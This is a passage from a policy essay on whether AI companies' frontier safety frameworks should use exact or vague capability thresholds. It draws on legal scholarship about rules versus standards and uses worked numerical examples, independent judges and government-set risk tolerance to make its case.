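Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this. But the company could resist such a declaration only because phrases like "substantially uplift" in its thresholds left room to argue. The trouble came from combining a vague threshold with a very burdensome response. Anthropic made the response less burdensome, but it could also have made the threshold more exact or let someone else decide whether a model had crossed it. Neither change would have removed the incentive completely, because a company that dreads the result can still run a weaker test, for instance by giving the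 model fewer attempts. Still, Anthropic's experience is a better argument for less burdensome responses and independent judges than for vague thresholds.

Competition gives companies another reason to want flexibility, because a fixed threshold can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But judging a model's risk relative to competitors' models can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", a gradual rise in total risk.

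A company can separate these two problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes "enabling capability thresholds", which identify abilities that could lead to extreme harm without more safeguards. It also describes thresholds for deciding whether a model with those abilities is safe enough to release or train further once the safeguards are in place. Competitors' behaviour is a plausible reason to adjust the release decision, but it doesn't affect whether the model has the dangerous ability. A company could therefore keep an exact and fixed capability threshold while keeping some freedom in its response. Everyone would then know that the model was dangerous and that the company was releasing it partly because of what others had done.

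The law may also encourage vagueness, because exact commitments increase a company's exposure to fines in California. This helps explain why companies write vaguely, but it doesn't suggest that vague frameworks are safer. If anything, it gives graders more reason to penalise vagueness, because otherwise legal risk might be the main outside pressure on a company's wording. Lawmakers could help by treating small departures from a framework leniently when a company reports them promptly.

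An exact promise is worth little if the company can't keep it, which limits the case against vagueness. Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's revision as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anyone who accepts that criticism should also want companies to be careful about what they promise. Alaga and colleagues' rubric includes a separate grade for feasibility, so an impossible promise would lose marks however clearly the company had written it. Graders would ask whether the necessary science exists yet, whether it will exist by the time the company needs it, and whether anyone has done the same thing before.

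### Rules and standards

Lawyers have argued about this trade-off for much longer than AI companies have. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, or principle. Drivers and police can easily apply the rule, but it is too strict on an empty road and too lenient in fog. The standard suits both conditions, but drivers may not know whether they have complied until someone stops them.

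The legal scholar Colin Diver analysed the problem in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). He thought a good rule should use words with a clear and shared meaning, be easy to apply to real cases, and produce the behaviour its authors want. These qualities often conflict, as in his example of a rule to keep unsafe pilots out of commercial aircraft. A ban on pilots over 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy older pilots and misses sick younger ones. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" fits the purpose much better, but people will disagree about who they are. Regulators could instead publish long tables that combine many medical measurements, which might be both clear and accurate but would be a lot of work to use.

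AI thresholds have the same problems. xAI's old limit on dishonest answers resembled the age limit because anyone could check it, but it had little to do with catastrophe. Google DeepMind's "sufficient uplift" resembles "unreasonable risk". Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is closer to the medical tables because it is detailed but hard to test. A grader who checks only for clear wording will miss two of Diver's three qualities.

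In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow asked when precision is worth the effort. A rule takes more work to write because its drafters have to settle the details before anyone acts, while a standard takes more work to use because people have to settle them in every case. Rules therefore tend to be worthwhile when the same kind of case comes up often.

Here is an invented example. An exact threshold takes 60 weeks of staff time to design and 2 weeks to apply to each model. A vague one takes 5 weeks to write, but staff spend 12 weeks arguing about each model. For n models, the totals are:

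Exact: 60 + 2n weeks

Vague: 5 + 12n weeks

The exact threshold takes less staff time than the vague one from the sixth model onwards, when the totals are 72 and 77 weeks. But if models outgrow the test after four releases, the company will have spent 68 weeks instead of 53 and will have to design another test. Fast progress can therefore mean that precision isn't worth the time for a single company. Six companies sharing the threshold would make up the time after releasing only one model each, which is a good reason to develop thresholds together. Safety matters as well as staff time, and preventing even one disaster would justify the extra 15 weeks.

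Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI regulation. They proposed four questions for deciding how specific a legal requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do companies' incentives match the aim of the regulation?

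A specific rule can easily be ineffective or needlessly burdensome if people understand the risk poorly. But if companies' interests differ from the public's, regulators should either write more specific rules or watch closely how companies apply broad principles.

Schuett and colleagues concluded that a law requiring safety frameworks should stay fairly abstract for now, because the risks were changing quickly, attempts to set capability thresholds were new, there were no best practices for testing, and experts disagreed about which safeguards would be adequate. They also pointed to the US nuclear industry, where regulators began with specific requirements that proved burdensome and failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s, the regulators moved towards broader principles. The comparison is imperfect because, as Schuett and colleagues note, nuclear regulators initially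 knew more than the industry, while in AI most of the expertise is inside the companies.

This is an argument against vague frameworks. Schuett and colleagues wanted the law to be abstract because companies know more and can fill in the details. In their model, each level of regulation is more specific than the one above it, from legislation down to voluntary standards. A company's own framework is lower still. If the law requires thresholds and the framework sets them at "meaningful uplift", nobody has filled in the details. Schuett and Anderljung saw no contradiction between supporting abstract law and supporting precise frameworks. In the same year, they joined Alaga in proposing that graders penalise imprecise frameworks.

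A vague threshold also differs from a legal standard in who interprets it. A police officer or judge decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable, and people can learn from earlier cases what the word means. When an AI company promises to act on "meaningful" uplift, the company itself decides what counts as meaningful. The legal case for standards depends on someone other than the regulated party interpreting them, and Schuett and colleagues accordingly recommend close oversight by regulators and third parties.

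Their approach also suggests treating different parts of a framework differently. They thought rules about what companies must report could already be quite specific, because it was fairly clear what governments needed to know and companies had reasons to keep it secret. Stelling and colleagues found a similar difference in company frameworks. A company that combined the best existing provisions would score 74 percent for security measures but only 40 percent for measures against misuse.

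### When an exact threshold does worse

Suppose a company will release ten models. The first raises novices' success rate at a cyberattack exercise by 4 percentage points, the second by 8, and so on up to 40. A model is dangerous if the increase is at least 20 points, although nobody knows this when the company writes its framework. Six of the ten models therefore need safeguards.

In one case, the company writes its framework with hardly any evidence and later faces little commercial pressure. If it chooses an exact threshold, it guesses 35 points and sticks to it. If it writes "meaningful uplift" instead, it follows the latest research and starts adding safeguards at 25 points.

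In the other case, the company has good evidence from the start but faces heavy pressure. Its exact threshold would be 22 points. With the vague wording, it would keep finding reasons why the uplift wasn't yet meaningful, and would act only at 35.

The table shows how many dangerous models the company would release without safeguards.

| Threshold | Poor evidence, little pressure | Good evidence, heavy pressure |
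|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 | 1 |
| Vague | 2 | 4 |

In the first column, the exact threshold does worse because it is 15 points too high, while the company's later judgement is only 5 points too high. In the second column, the exact threshold does better because it is off by 2 points, while the company's judgement is off by 15. In general, an exact threshold is better if the early guess is closer to the truth than the company's later judgement, made under pressure, would be.

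The company could also guess too low. If it had chosen 8 points instead of 35, it would have applied safeguards to all six dangerous models, but also to three harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the safeguards were a few filters. But if the response were a pause in development, the company would probably abandon the threshold before reaching a dangerous model.

Real companies may often face poor evidence and heavy pressure together, particularly with new weapons and automated AI research. In that case, with these numbers, either wording would let four dangerous models through. The exact threshold would still have one advantage, because outsiders could see the 35 and argue that it was too high before the company released anything. With the vague threshold, they would learn how the company interpreted "meaningful" only from its decisions.

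The example also assumes the company sticks to its exact threshold under pressure. If it can quietly change 22 to 35, the exact threshold is no better than the vague one, so the rules for revising the number matter almost as much as the number.

### Learning or accountability?

Stelling and colleagues think whether vagueness is a defect depends on what a framework is for. If it mainly helps a company learn how to manage risk, then discretionary language and postponed decisions may be appropriate, because the company needs to adapt as it finds out what works. If it is meant to let regulators and the public hold the company responsible, the same features are more worrying. They don't say which purpose should come first, but they find that current frameworks are better suited to learning.

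This useful distinction explains why reasonable people can read the same document so differently. An engineer may see a sensible working plan where a regulator sees an empty promise. But vagueness is a worse way to learn than the distinction suggests.

A company can learn from a threshold only if it can discover that the threshold was wrong. If it expects danger to begin at 15 points, it can compare that figure with new evidence and correct it, whereas almost any result will seem to fit a threshold of "meaningful" uplift. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold safety buffer was exact enough to fail, so the company could learn from it. Vague goals can also confuse a company's staff. If some think "strong security" means stopping a criminal gang and others a rogue employee, they will do different work and may not realise that they disagree.

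Companies need freedom to change their minds as they learn, and perhaps some privacy. A company could write exact thresholds internally, try them on several models and publish them once it was confident in them. This would keep embarrassing mistakes private, but other companies couldn't learn from those mistakes, and outsiders would have to trust that the internal thresholds existed.

But public frameworks can no longer be only learning exercises, because California enforces them, the European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to write them, and companies cite theirs as evidence that they are responsible. A company that wants credit for making commitments while staying free to experiment should have to say which passages are commitments and which are experimental.

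Anthropic has moved in this direction with its July 2026 policy, which has separate sections for its recommendations to the whole industry, its own roadmap of safety goals, and its reports on current risks. The separation lets readers distinguish ambitions for the industry from plans for one company and makes hopes harder to mistake for promises, but it doesn't make any particular promise stronger.

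### Being exact without being stuck

A company can publish a provisional number together with the rules for changing it. Alaga and colleagues recommend something similar. They want frameworks to state the conditions under which they are valid and the points at which the company must update them before going any further. An invented clause might read:

> Until 31 December 2027, we will treat an increase of 15 percentage points as meaningful. We will review this figure by that date, or sooner if novices without AI start to succeed more than 30 percent of the time. If we have not published a replacement, the 15-point figure will remain in force. A higher figure will not apply to any model we have already begun to train.

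The last two sentences matter most. If the number expired, a company could get rid of it by missing its own deadline. If a higher number could apply to a finished model, the company could see the model's score first and then set the threshold just above it. The company could still raise the number shortly before training a new model, but it wouldn't yet know how that model would score.

A provisional number can still do harm. People may forget that a threshold of 15 was a guess and start to treat 14 as safe. If the world changes quickly, keeping the old figure in force could also leave a company with an absurd threshold, although the company could fix this by publishing a better one.

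A cautious default deals with tests that give no clear answer. The company adds safeguards unless it can show that they are unnecessary, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. How much doubt should trigger the default depends on what the response costs. If a measure would completely prevent the harm, it is worth taking when

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of the measure ÷ cost of the harm

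Suppose the harm would mean a loss of 100 units, adding filters a loss of 2 and pausing a loss of 30. The company should add the filters if there is more than a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous, but pause only if the chance is above 30 percent. If the filters prevented only half of the harm, the threshold for adding them would rise to 4 percent. A single phrase such as "cannot rule out" can't cover all of these cases, so a framework should set a different level of doubt for each response.

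The formula also shows why people disagree so strongly about pauses. If the harm were 10,000 units instead of 100, a pause would be worthwhile even if the chance of harm were only 0.3 percent. Someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears an expensive cyberattack can agree about the evidence and still want very different defaults. A company can't settle that disagreement by improving its tests, but it can say which harm it has in mind.

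Publishing the reasons for each change, as Stelling and colleagues recommend, is useful but easy to do badly. Anthropic's policy page offers redlines, which are copies with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which made the biggest changes. Anthropic did explain that version at length elsewhere, but readers need a redline to see what changed as well as an explanation to understand why. Neither prevents a company from making a bad change. Even a company that explains itself well has shown that it will give up a promise when circumstances change, so people may reasonably rely less on its next one.

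The main weakness of vague thresholds is that the company interprets its own words, and an outside judge would address this. METR's reviews of Anthropic come close, but METR can only give an opinion. If its decisions were binding and public, they would also make the threshold more precise over time. For example, if the judge ruled that an increase of 12 points wasn't meaningful and that an increase of 19 was, companies would then need to argue only about increases in between, much as earlier court cases help drivers understand what counts as "reasonable" driving.

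This would suit a field in which it is easier to judge a particular case than to write a general rule. Schuett and colleagues similarly assume that regulators are better at assessing what a company has done than at setting detailed rules in advance. But few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. The judge would also need confidential data and time to examine it. A decision that took six months might come after the company had replaced the model. Safeguards could stay on by default until the judge decided, which would give the company a good reason to hand over its data quickly.

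### Should governments set the thresholds?

A threshold set by government would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so the careful ones would have less to fear from competition. A company also couldn't rewrite it before an important release. But in 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought that legislators, regulators and standards bodies were badly placed to write detailed requirements for safety frameworks, because these institutions lacked the companies' expertise and private data and might be unable to update the requirements quickly enough. Governments can most easily set a limit on something simple to count, as the EU did with its compute threshold.

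Governments are much better placed to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is mainly a question of values, and AI engineers have no special authority to answer it. The Frontier Model Forum itself thinks setting risk thresholds involves difficult trade-offs and should follow a discussion among everyone affected. Schuett and colleagues suggest asking whether companies are willing to take considerably more risk than society is. If they are, it makes little sense to let each company choose its own risk tolerance, as the EU's Code of Practice does now.

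A government could therefore set the tolerance and leave companies to work out which capabilities would exceed it. For example, it might decide that no model should raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one in 1,000. Each company would then publish the capability threshold it believed would keep it within that limit and explain its reasoning. Estimating the chance would still be very hard, and one company might choose 15 points of uplift while another chose 40. But because both thresholds would refer to the same limit, a regulator could ask the second company what evidence justified its higher figure.
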